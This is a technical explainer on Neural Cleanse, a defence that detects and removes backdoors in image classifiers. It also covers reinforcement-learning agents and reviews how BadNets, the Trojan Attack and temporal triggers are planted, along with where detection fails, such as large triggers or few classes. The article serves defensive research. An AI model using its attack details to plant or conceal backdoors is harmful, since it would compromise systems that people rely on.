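# Neural Cleanse: finding and removing backdoor triggers in image classifiers and in reinforcement-learning agents

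## What a backdoor is and what the defender has to work with

Neural Cleanse is a method for detecting and removing backdoors in trained image classifiers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), tested the method on several backdoored networks they had built, including one that recognises German traffic signs. That network classifies 96.51% of ordinary test photographs correctly, against 96.83% for a network trained the same way without a backdoor. When a white square of 4 by 4 pixels is added to the bottom right corner of the photographs, the network labels 97.40% of them as one particular sign, which the researchers had picked at random beforehand, almost regardless of which sign the photograph shows.

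A classifier takes an input, here an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, here 43 traffic signs. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers agree with the labels on a large set of example images. The white square is called the original trigger to distinguish it from the reconstructed trigger that the defender's search will later produce, which may look different. The target class is the sign that the square makes the classifier choose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images classified as the target class, here 97.40%.

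The gap of a third of a percentage point in ordinary accuracy is too small to raise suspicion. People accept a classifier because it does well on test images, which don't contain the trigger. Nobody can test every possible image, so the backdoor can remain undetected indefinitely.

Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that an honestly trained network misclassifies them. Wang and colleagues give two differences: an adversarial alteration works only on the image for which it was computed, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the network. The first difference doesn't always hold. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites earlier work on "universal" perturbations, single alterations that mislead a network on many different images. It describes adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models", and tampering is the more reliable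 way to distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples.

Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that pushes all images into one class, but clean networks have such changes too. If there is no limit on the size of the change, one can always be found, such as painting a stop sign over the whole picture. The existence of such a change is therefore not evidence of tampering, so the method has to go by its size.

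### Two ways to plant one

Neural Cleanse faced two attacks in its 2019 tests. They differ in what the attacker needs.

BadNets poisons the training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, stamps the trigger on a random subset of the training images, labels those images with the target class, and then trains the network more or less as usual. Training reduces the error on all the labels, including the false ones, so the network learns to classify normal images correctly and to assign images with the trigger to the target class. For the traffic-sign network and the other networks they attacked this way, Wang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training images.

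Gu and colleagues considered two ways a user might end up with a backdoored network. The user may send a network design and a dataset to an outside firm for training, or may download a finished network and adapt it. In the outsourcing case the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector, and the same weights must both classify clean images and respond to the trigger. In a classifier of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a network for US traffic signs, stickers about the size of a Post-it note caused more than 90% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

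Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, so a defender might be able to remove the backdoor by removing those neurons. But the backdoor survived fairly thorough retraining. When they replaced the last layers of the US network and trained the new ones from scratch on clean Swedish signs, the network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. Adapting a downloaded network to a new task therefore may not remove a backdoor.

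*BadNets* also includes attacks without a single target class. One makes the model classify every triggered digit as the next digit up, and another makes it assign triggered signs to a random wrong class. *Neural Cleanse* uses a narrower definition, in which the trigger makes the model assign arbitrary inputs to the same class.

The Trojan Attack, introduced in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), is for an attacker who has someone else's trained network but none of its training data. The attacker starts with the outline of a trigger, such as the shape of a logo, and chooses one or a few neurons inside the network that respond readily to the pixels within that outline. Optimisation then adjusts the colours of those pixels to make the chosen neurons fire as strongly as possible. In Liu and colleagues' example, tuning a plain logo raises a neuron's value from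 0.1 to 10.

The attacker still needs images to retrain on. For each class, Liu and colleagues start from an average of unrelated face images and adjust it until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person it stands for, but it works for retraining. Each synthetic image is used twice, once unstamped with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and given the target label. Retraining changes only the layers between the chosen neurons and the output. The attack takes minutes to hours, whereas training the original network may have taken weeks. In their demonstration on a face-recognition network, the network classified stamped photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott as the actor A.J. Buckley.

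Liu and colleagues tried an arbitrary logo as the trigger and found that it hardly worked. Such a logo has a small, even effect on most neurons, so retraining has to inflate many weights before the logo can force an output, and this damages the network's normal behaviour. A trigger designed to excite a few neurons requires much less change to the weights. It also changes the defender's problem, because the backdoor then depends on those neurons, and patterns other than the original trigger may excite them.

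The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies BadNets as backdoor poisoning and the Trojan Attack as model poisoning. It says poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over training. In the real incidents it lists, including those involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, attackers fed bad data to systems that kept learning after release, and none of the incidents involved a hidden trigger. The evidence on the kind of backdoor Neural Cleanse is designed to find comes from networks that researchers infected themselves.

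### The defender's position

The defender in *Neural Cleanse* is a user who has received a trained network and doesn't know whether it is infected. This user has the network itself, weights included, along with a set of correctly labelled clean samples and enough computing power to test and modify the network. The user doesn't have the poisoned training images, and doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. (In their own experiments Wang and colleagues mostly ran the search on clean training images, and they report that test images work about as well.)

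Neural Cleanse needs both the model's parameters and clean data, according to a comparison of nine defences in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026). A defender who can only send queries to the network and read its answers therefore can't use it.

Wang and colleagues also make assumptions about the attacker. They allow for several infected classes and for several triggers aimed at the same class, but they assume that most classes are clean and that the trigger is small, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid using many backdoors or a large trigger. The method depends on both assumptions, since it uses the clean majority as a baseline and looks for a class that the network will assign to images after an unusually small change.

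The defender uses these resources to pursue three goals. Detection means deciding whether the network has a backdoor and, if so, which class it targets. Identification means reconstructing the trigger. Mitigation means making the backdoor useless, either by filtering out triggered inputs as they arrive or by changing the network so that the trigger no longer works but accuracy on clean inputs is preserved.

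Throwing a suspect network away is sometimes the right choice, but Wang and colleagues point out that the user may not have a replacement. The user may have an unusual task that no other supplier covers, may depend on one particular pre-trained network, or may have only the infected network and some validation images, which makes training a new one impossible. Scanning incoming images for suspicious patches is also difficult, because a trigger can have any shape and the user doesn't know what to look for.

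### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect the inputs it receives next, whereas an image classifier's output for one image has no effect on the next image. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of a course on reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The Atari game Breakout, in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, can illustrate them.

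The player is the agent and the game is its environment. A state is a complete description of the game at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives of the state, and it may be incomplete. For example, a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. At each time step the agent chooses an action, such as moving the paddle left, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, here a neural network. An episode is one run of play from start to finish.

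The agent's goal is a high return, which is the total reward over an episode. Often later rewards count for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A value function estimates the return to expect. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on.

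Where the agent has a short list of possible actions, as in Atari games, its policy closely resembles a classifier, since it takes in an image and outputs a probability for each action. OpenAI makes the same comparison. This similarity is a reason to try Neural Cleanse on an agent, with actions in place of classes. But no one has labelled each frame with a correct action, and a robot arm whose actions are continuous quantities has no list of classes for the method to go through.

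An attacker's success also needs a different measure, since one bad move may not reduce the agent's return. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) defines success through expected return, $R$. Let $\pi^*$ be a normally trained policy, $\tilde{\pi}$ the backdoored one, $\mathcal{E}$ the clean environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ the same environment with the trigger appearing in it. The attacker wants $R(\tilde{\pi}, \mathcal{E})$ to stay within a small margin of $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E})$, and $R(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})$ to fall as far below $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E})$ as possible. The paper adds a check that $\pi^*$ should do about equally well in both environments, since a trigger that also ruined a normal agent would just be an obstacle.

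### Patch triggers and temporal triggers

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the triggers in this field into instant and sequential ones. The names "patch trigger" and "temporal trigger" describe the usual cases more directly.

A patch trigger is a small visual change to what the agent observes at one time step. In *TrojDRL* it is a 3-by-3-pixel square in the upper left corner of the Atari frame. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker overrides the agent's choice whenever the patch appears during training, making it take a target action half the time and some other action the other half. The attacker also gives a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for anything else. Poisoning only 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) was enough. Afterwards the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was on the screen. In Breakout, the backdoored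 agent lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive triggered states, while a normal agent with the same patch lasted 723.

A temporal trigger is a sequence of events over several time steps. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted one in agents that control simulated bodies in two-player contests such as sumo and racing. The attacker can't edit the victim's observations and can only act as the opponent. They compare this to traffic, where an attacker can drive a car into another car's camera view but can't make a landmark vanish. The trigger is therefore something the opponent does, and in the main experiments the opponent stood still for a while.

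To build the backdoor, the attackers trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They recorded games in which play switched from the winning policy to the losing one when the opponent showed the trigger, then trained a single network to imitate the recordings. That network has a memory of earlier observations, so it can keep losing after the trigger ends. The victim's winning rate dropped by 17 to 37 percentage points across four games. The largest drop was in a race between humanoid bodies, where most of the missing wins became ties and defeats became rarer. Longer triggers generally worked better. In a race between four-legged bodies, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step trigger.

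A temporal trigger doesn't need an opponent. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) hid one in the stream of jobs that reaches a cloud-computing scheduler. Their trigger is a set of conditions on consecutive readings, such as the first exceeding the second by less than 20 and the third exceeding the second by more than 10. Each reading looks normal by itself, and only the relation between them activates the backdoor.

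Chen and colleagues treat the patch trigger as the special case of a trigger with length 1, and note that temporal triggers often run over tens or hundreds of steps. Neural Cleanse searches by altering the pixels of a single image, so it covers the special case but cannot represent a trigger such as "the opponent stands still for thirty steps". To find such a trigger, a defender has to search through sequences of events in an environment that changes with every move the agent makes.

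## Step one: reconstruct the smallest trigger for each class

Neural Cleanse treats every class as a possible target class. For each one, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network put all images into that class, so a network with 43 classes yields 43 reconstructed triggers. Most or all of these will belong to clean classes. Step two compares their sizes to see whether one is suspiciously small.

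### The short cut

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. In their simplest drawing, classes A, B and C lie in that order along a line. An image in C has to cross all of B to reach A, so making a clean network classify every image as A takes a large change. A backdoor for class A adds a second direction, along which only the amount of trigger in the image changes. A short move in that direction takes images from B or C into A, and they keep the features that made them B or C.

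The size of the trigger sets a ceiling on the length of that move. If a square of 16 pixels sends every image to class $t$, then a change of 16 pixels is enough, and the smallest sufficient change can't be larger than that. Let $|T_t|$ be the size of the trigger, and let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the smallest change that makes the network classify any image as $t$. Wang and colleagues then expect, for an infected class $t$ and all clean classes $i$,

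$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left half is nearly true by definition. It holds exactly only if the trigger works on every image, and the white square on the traffic signs fails on a few. The right half also requires that forcing all images into a clean class take a much larger change than the trigger, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. It did hold in the six infected networks that Wang and colleagues examined, where the target class always needed a smaller change than any clean class.

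The inequality concerns the smallest change that exists, which the search may not find. If the search does badly on the infected class, the reconstructed trigger will be too large and the backdoor may go unnoticed.

### Mask, pattern and objective

To search through triggers, the method has to describe any possible trigger by a set of numbers that it can adjust. Wang and colleagues use two parts. The mask, $m$, has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which determines how strongly the trigger overwrites the image there. The pattern, $\Delta$, is an image of the same size as the input and holds the colours to write. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives a new image $x'$:

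$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $c$ is its colour channel (red, green or blue). A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel's original colour with the pattern's, a value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and values in between blend the two. For example, a pixel value of 100, a pattern value of 255 and a mask value of 0.5 give 177.5. Each pixel has a single mask value that applies to all three channels.

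The attacker's white square fits this description, with a mask of 1 at sixteen positions and 0 everywhere else. The attacker needs only those two values, but the search must also allow values in between because it uses gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change to each number would affect the result, then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that helps. Such small changes would be impossible if every mask value had to be 0 or 1.

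For a class $y_t$ under test, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $f(x')$ is the network's output for the stamped image, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to class $y_t$. The cross-entropy is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a smaller mask counts relative to a more reliable misclassification. $X$ is the defender's set of clean images, and the same mask and pattern must work for all of them. The network's weights stay fixed.

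The penalty applies only to the mask, so the trigger's colours don't affect it. Turning a black pixel white adds the same penalty as turning it dark grey if the mask value is the same. The L1 norm is the sum of the mask values, so it equals the number of overwritten pixels only when every mask value is 0 or 1, as with the white square. A norm of 12 could mean 12 pixels fully overwritten or 120 pixels overwritten at a tenth of full strength.

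In practice, the search tends to find faint, widespread changes. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, ran it on a clean network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and looked for a trigger that makes the network classify planes as dogs. The trigger it found altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, and many of the mask values were below 0.1. These faint changes contributed to the trigger's success. When the researchers set the smallest ones to zero, step by step, the success rate began to fall quickly once about 150 altered pixels were left.

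Tao and colleagues trace the problem to the product $m \cdot \Delta$ in the stamping formula. Because the search adjusts both factors at once, it can settle in a local optimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. This may happen because a change of colour barely changes the stamped image where the mask is nearly zero, so the search gets little information about which colour would have worked there. They drop the mask and adjust the pixel changes directly. For the same pair of classes, their method found a trigger that needed only 39 pixels and worked more often (83% against 66%).

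### How the search keeps its success rate at 99%

A fixed $\lambda$ would be hard to choose, because a value that is too small leaves the mask larger than necessary, and one that is too large shrinks it until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search, aiming for the trigger to send more than 99% of the clean images to the tested class. They found that detection doesn't depend much on the exact value of this threshold.

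The full rule is in the code. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the program that runs the search, starts $\lambda$ at zero, so that the search first finds some trigger that works, whatever its size. Once the success rate has stayed at 99% or above for ten steps in a row, $\lambda$ takes an initial value that the user has chosen. After that, ten successive steps at or above 99% multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5, which puts more pressure on the mask to shrink. Ten successive steps below 99% divide it by about 1.84, so the pressure eases faster than it builds up. (A comment in the program gives the second factor as the square root of the first. The code raises 1.5 to the power 1.5 instead, which anyone rewriting the method from the comment would get wrong.)

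The mask values must also stay between 0 and 1 during gradient descent. For each one, the program adjusts an unrestricted number $w$ and computes $m = \tanh(w)/2 + 0.5$, which always stays in that range. It does the same for the pattern, scaled to pixel values from 0 to 255.

The whole of step one is then a loop over the classes:

1. Choose the next class $t$. Reset the mask and the pattern to their starting values, and set $\lambda$ to zero.
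2. Take a batch of 32 clean images, stamp the current trigger on each of them and run them through the network.
3. Compute the objective for class $t$, and move the mask and the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. After a set number of batches, which together make one step, work out the average success rate and the average mask size. If the success rate is at least 99% and the mask is smaller than any saved so far, save the mask and its pattern.
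5. Adjust $\lambda$ by the rule above.
6. Return to the second stage, unless the permitted number of steps has run out or the search has stalled. It counts as stalled when $\lambda$ has gone both up and down at least once and the best mask has shrunk by less than 1% at each of the last 20 steps.
7. Record the smallest saved mask, its pattern and its L1 norm, and go on to the next class.

Because of the fourth stage, the search returns the smallest mask that worked at any point. The mask at the end of the search may be larger or may no longer work.

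The loop also finds working triggers for clean classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a paper on data poisoning, reports that Neural Cleanse found a trigger with a high success rate for any class, infected or not, in networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looks like an airplane, so it is reasonable for the network to classify images containing it as airplanes. The schedule for $\lambda$ keeps the success rate roughly constant across infected and clean classes so that their trigger sizes can be compared.

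Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) reverse the comparison in *CLIP-Inspector*, which searches for backdoors in adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They let the change cover the whole image but limit it to 4/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, then compare how often the best change within that limit succeeds. They chose this design because searching for a small mask works badly for the faint, spread-out triggers they were looking for.

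### What the search costs

Reconstruction time grows in proportion to the number of classes. For YouTube Face, a network that recognises 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. The traffic-sign network, with 43 classes, takes roughly ten minutes.

Search time also depends on the size of the network and its images. Wang and colleagues put a full search at up to 17 days for their most demanding models, such as the face-recognition networks that Liu and colleagues had infected with the Trojan Attack. Those networks have 2,622 classes, so 17 days works out to about nine minutes per class. They have 16 layers and take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the YouTube Face network has 8 layers and takes images of 55 by 47. Tao and colleagues also measured about nine minutes per trigger on ImageNet, using 224-by-224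 images. At that rate, searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take a little over six days. Splitting the classes among several graphics cards divides the time but doesn't change how it grows with the number of classes.

Wang and colleagues save computing time by stopping the search early for most classes. They noticed that the search finds an approximate trigger within its first few iterations and spends the rest refining it. So they start the search for every class, rank the classes by mask size after each iteration, and track the 100 with the smallest masks. On YouTube Face, after ten iterations, around 80 of these 100 classes stayed on the list from each iteration to the next. The first pass ends when more than 50 have stayed on the list in each of ten consecutive iterations. The full search then covers only the 100 classes on the list and another 100 drawn at random,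 which show how large a normal trigger is in this network.

The first pass took 35 minutes and the full search on the selected classes took 44, for a total of 1.3 hours and a time saving of 75%. The infected class was among those selected, and its anomaly index, which step two uses to judge how far a class stands out, was almost the same as after the complete search (3.92 against 3.91). Its position in the ranking took about 12 iterations to settle, slightly longer than the first pass needs, but it only had to be in the top 100. The researchers used the same scheme for the Trojan Attack networks, so they never completed the search for most classes in those networks.

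*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a scanner by Harikumar and colleagues that searches for a trigger without fixing the target class in advance, so search time doesn't depend on the number of classes. Jindal and colleagues saved time by testing only 50 candidate classes per model. They made sure the attacker's target was among the 50, which is fine for an experiment but impossible for a defender who doesn't know the target.

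### How close the reconstructed trigger comes to the original

Wang and colleagues had the original triggers for their six infected networks, so they could compare them with the triggers the search found. Four networks carry a BadNets backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), YouTube Face, and PubFig (faces of 65 people). The other two are the Trojan Attack networks, one triggered by a square and the other by a watermark of text and a symbol. The sizes below are L1 norms of the mask.

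| Network | Attack | Original trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Overlap of activated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BadNets | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | BadNets | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | BadNets | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

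All the reconstructed triggers are smaller than the originals and work at least as well. Each makes its network misclassify more than 97.5% of images, compared with a little over 97% for the weakest original. This is unsurprising, since the search optimises for small, effective triggers.

In the BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger appears in the same corner as the white square and looks roughly like it. On MNIST and PubFig some pixels are missing, and in the networks that take colour images many of the pixels aren't white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. Training doesn't necessarily teach the network the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so a slightly different pattern may activate the backdoor more effectively than the attacker's. The objective also penalises size, so the search drops any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. On PubFig,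 less than a third of the square was enough.

In the Trojan Attack networks, by contrast, the reconstructed triggers appear elsewhere in the image and don't resemble the originals. Wang and colleagues describe both reconstructions as at least an order of magnitude smaller, which is right for the square (about 11 times) but overstated for the watermark (about 6 times). They attribute the mismatch to the attack's retraining, which also affects neurons other than the chosen ones, so that many different patterns can set off the backdoor. The search returns the smallest such pattern it can find instead of the attacker's much larger trigger.

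The reconstructed trigger can be smaller than the attacker's. This doesn't hurt detection and may even help, because a smaller mask makes the infected class stand out more. But it makes the reconstruction poor evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like. A defender who finds a faint smudge on the left of the image can't conclude that the attacker used one.

Two patterns that look different might still affect the network in the same way, so the researchers also compared their effects on its neurons. They looked at the second-to-last layer, where the network has already turned the image into abstract features, and ranked the neurons by how much more strongly they respond to triggered images than to clean ones. The attack still worked when the researchers kept only the top 1% and set all the other neurons in the layer to zero.

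The reconstructed triggers activate these neurons. In the GTSRB network, their average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the original. In the other BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger produced between 74% and 89% of the original's activation. In the two Trojan Attack networks it produced about half, which was still several times the level on clean images.

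The last column of the table gives a stricter comparison. Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists would give a ratio of 1. The ratio is between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets networks and about 0.1 for the Trojan Attack networks. Because the two lists are the same length, a ratio of 0.1 means that they share only about a fifth of their neurons.

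Some of these ratios are based on very few neurons. The layer has 512 neurons in the MNIST and GTSRB networks, so the top 1% is about five, and 160 in YouTube Face, where it is one or two. PubFig is the most informative comparison because it uses the same 16-layer design as the Trojan Attack networks, with about 40 neurons in the top 1%. Its ratio is 0.775, compared with 0.1 for theirs, so the difference probably comes from the attack rather than the size of the network. Repairs that use the reconstructed trigger to locate the right neurons work less well when the two sets of neurons differ.

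### Harder patterns and deeper networks

The Trojan Attack results suggested that the search has more trouble with complicated triggers than with simple ones like the plain white square. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving every pixel of the square a random colour. They planted the new trigger in all four BadNets tasks, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor each time. It also worked on triangles and checkerboards in the traffic-sign task. These tests measured detection and repair, not how closely the reconstructed patterns matched the random colours. They show that the search still finds a small pattern for the infected class when the trigger is irregular. All of these triggers were fixed patches, and triggers that move or change from image to image are a harder problem.

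Reconstruction got worse as the network got deeper, and depth mattered more than the colours. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the original code on four networks with 19 to 152 layers, whereas Wang and colleagues had used networks with 4 to 16. Qiu and colleagues chose easy triggers, a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on more than 99% of images. They suggest that depth may have hurt reconstruction because deep networks turn an image into more abstract features, which could make it harder for the search to work back to the pixels.

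### Settings that spoil the search

In several cases, people who tried the published code got poor detection and repair because their settings were wrong. Most optimisation settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, worked unchanged for all the networks the researchers tested. The settings to check for each new network are its input size, number of classes and, above all, image preprocessing.

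Some networks expect pixel values from 0 to 255, others from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and some expect the average colour to have been subtracted. Wang converts each image back to the range from 0 to 255, stamps the trigger on it, and converts the result to the format the network expects, which the user has to specify. If the network expects values from 0 to 1 but the user selects the setting for unprocessed images, the program blends pattern values of up to 255 into an image whose brightest pixel is 1. A mask value of 1/255 would then be enough to turn a black pixel white, so the masks could shrink to almost nothing for clean and infected classes alike, and comparing their sizes would do little to distinguish them.

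A failed search can also be misleading. If no trigger for a class ever reaches the 99% threshold, the program returns the last mask it tried, which may be tiny and useless. In step two, that mask could look like a suspiciously small trigger. A failed search can be identified in the log by the best mask size for that class, which is still infinity.

A reconstructed trigger that reaches the threshold may still fail on other images if the search used only a few. In their ImageNet tests, Tao and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search on 50 images per trigger with a threshold of 90%. On images the search hadn't used, the resulting triggers worked only 42% of the time on average. The network in these tests had no planted backdoor, but holding some clean images out of the search and testing each reconstructed trigger on them is a useful precaution for any network.

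The full search starts with $\lambda$ at zero, but the quick first pass for networks with many classes should start with $\lambda$ at its nonzero initial value. A search that starts from zero does nothing to shrink the mask in its first ten steps, and the first pass ranks the classes by mask size soon after that.

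## Step two: decide whether a trigger is suspiciously small

Step one produces one mask size per class, and no fixed cutoff separates suspicious masks from normal ones. A mask of size 100 covers about an eighth of an MNIST image but about a five-hundredth of a PubFig photograph. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each class's mask size with those of the other classes in the same network.

### The anomaly index

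To spot outliers, Wang and colleagues use medians for both the centre and the spread of the trigger sizes, rather than counting how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. An outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, which makes it look less unusual than it is. The median, the middle value of a sorted list, hardly changes when one value is extreme.

Let $s_i$ be the L1 norm of the mask for class $i$, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the median of these sizes over all classes. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance from $\tilde{s}$. The anomaly index $a_i$ is the distance of class $i$ from the median, divided by a scaled MAD:

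$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\, |s_j - \tilde{s}| \qquad\qquad a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. If the trigger sizes are normally distributed, an index of 2 means that a class's trigger size is about two standard deviations from the median.

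Neural Cleanse flags a class as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks, since they belong to classes that are hard to force images into. The network's index is the index of its smallest mask, and one flagged class is enough to declare the network infected.

Here is an invented example, a network with ten classes:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
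|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 12 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| Distance from the median | 44 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

With an even number of classes, the median is halfway between the two middle sizes, 55 and 57, so it is 56. The sorted distances from the median are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 44. The two middle distances are both 6, so the MAD is 6, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 8.9. The index of class 1 is 44/8.9, or about 4.9, well above the threshold. Class 2 has an index of 0.9. In this network, the test would flag any mask smaller than about 38.

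With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 1 would be only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because class 1 itself accounts for most of the spread.

A mask can't be smaller than zero, so the index of a small mask can't exceed $\tilde{s}/(1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD})$. In the example, this ceiling is 6.3. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, the ceiling is below 2, and the test won't flag any class, however small its trigger. The test is therefore poorly suited to networks whose clean classes vary widely in mask size.

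Mask sizes also tend to have a skewed distribution, since they can't go below zero but can be very large. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work showing that the MAD still works on such data. *DeepInspect*, a rival detector by Chen, Fu and colleagues, measures the spread using only the classes below the median, so that a few very large masks can't inflate the spread and hide a small one.

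The test can't work with two classes. Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is then always 0.67, whether or not the network is infected. The median is halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both classes lie at the same distance from it, the MAD equals that distance, and the index is 1/1.4826. An agent with only a few possible actions has nearly the same problem.

### Results on the six infected networks

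Wang and colleagues computed the index for each of their six infected networks and its clean counterpart. Every infected network scored above 3, and every clean one scored below 2.

That is a clear separation, but it rests on few networks. The two Trojan Attack networks started from the same face-recognition network, so there are only five different clean networks. Zero false alarms in five networks doesn't rule out a high false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flags 45% of clean networks would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

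In a normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the centre, so a clean class would rarely have an index above 3. Wang and colleagues reverse this reasoning when they state that an index above 3 means a probability of more than 99.7% that the network is infected. The probability that a class with such an index is infected also depends on how common backdoors are and on how many classes the defender has tested.

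The number of classes matters a lot. In YouTube Face, the test flagged the infected class and 23 clean ones. In Trojan Square it flagged one clean class, and in the other four infected networks none. (With the quicker search on YouTube Face, which fully examines only 200 classes, there were 9 false flags.)

A short calculation, which Wang and colleagues don't make, shows how many false flags to expect by chance. In a normal distribution, 2.28% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. YouTube Face has 1,283 classes, and

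$$1{,}283 \times 0.0228 \approx 29$$

About 29 classes in YouTube Face would be flagged even if none were infected. A network with 43 classes would have one false flag on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one if the classes varied independently. Raising the threshold to 3 would reduce the expected number of false flags on YouTube Face to fewer than two, and the infected class would still be flagged because its index is 3.91.

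The 23 false flags are therefore no more than chance would produce if mask sizes were normally distributed. Real mask sizes don't follow that distribution closely. The clean YouTube Face network scored below 2, so none of its 1,283 classes was flagged, which would be practically impossible with normally distributed sizes. The calculation shows why the threshold shouldn't be read as a 5% error rate, but it doesn't predict how many flags a particular network will have.

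Wang and colleagues don't regard the false flags as a serious problem. It really is easier to force images into the flagged classes than into the others, which is useful for the owner to know, and patching those classes does little harm. This is a reasonable answer for someone who has already decided to repair the network, but it doesn't help someone trying to decide whether a supplier has tampered with it.

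### Large triggers and many infected classes

The index can also miss a backdoor when step one has correctly found a trigger for the infected class. This happens if the trigger is large or if many classes are infected.

Wang and colleagues tested larger triggers on GTSRB by enlarging the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The reconstructed trigger grew as the square did. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's size was within the range of the clean classes and the index fell below 2.

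For instance, if the mask for class 1 in the invented example had a size of 40 instead of 12, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be 1.8.

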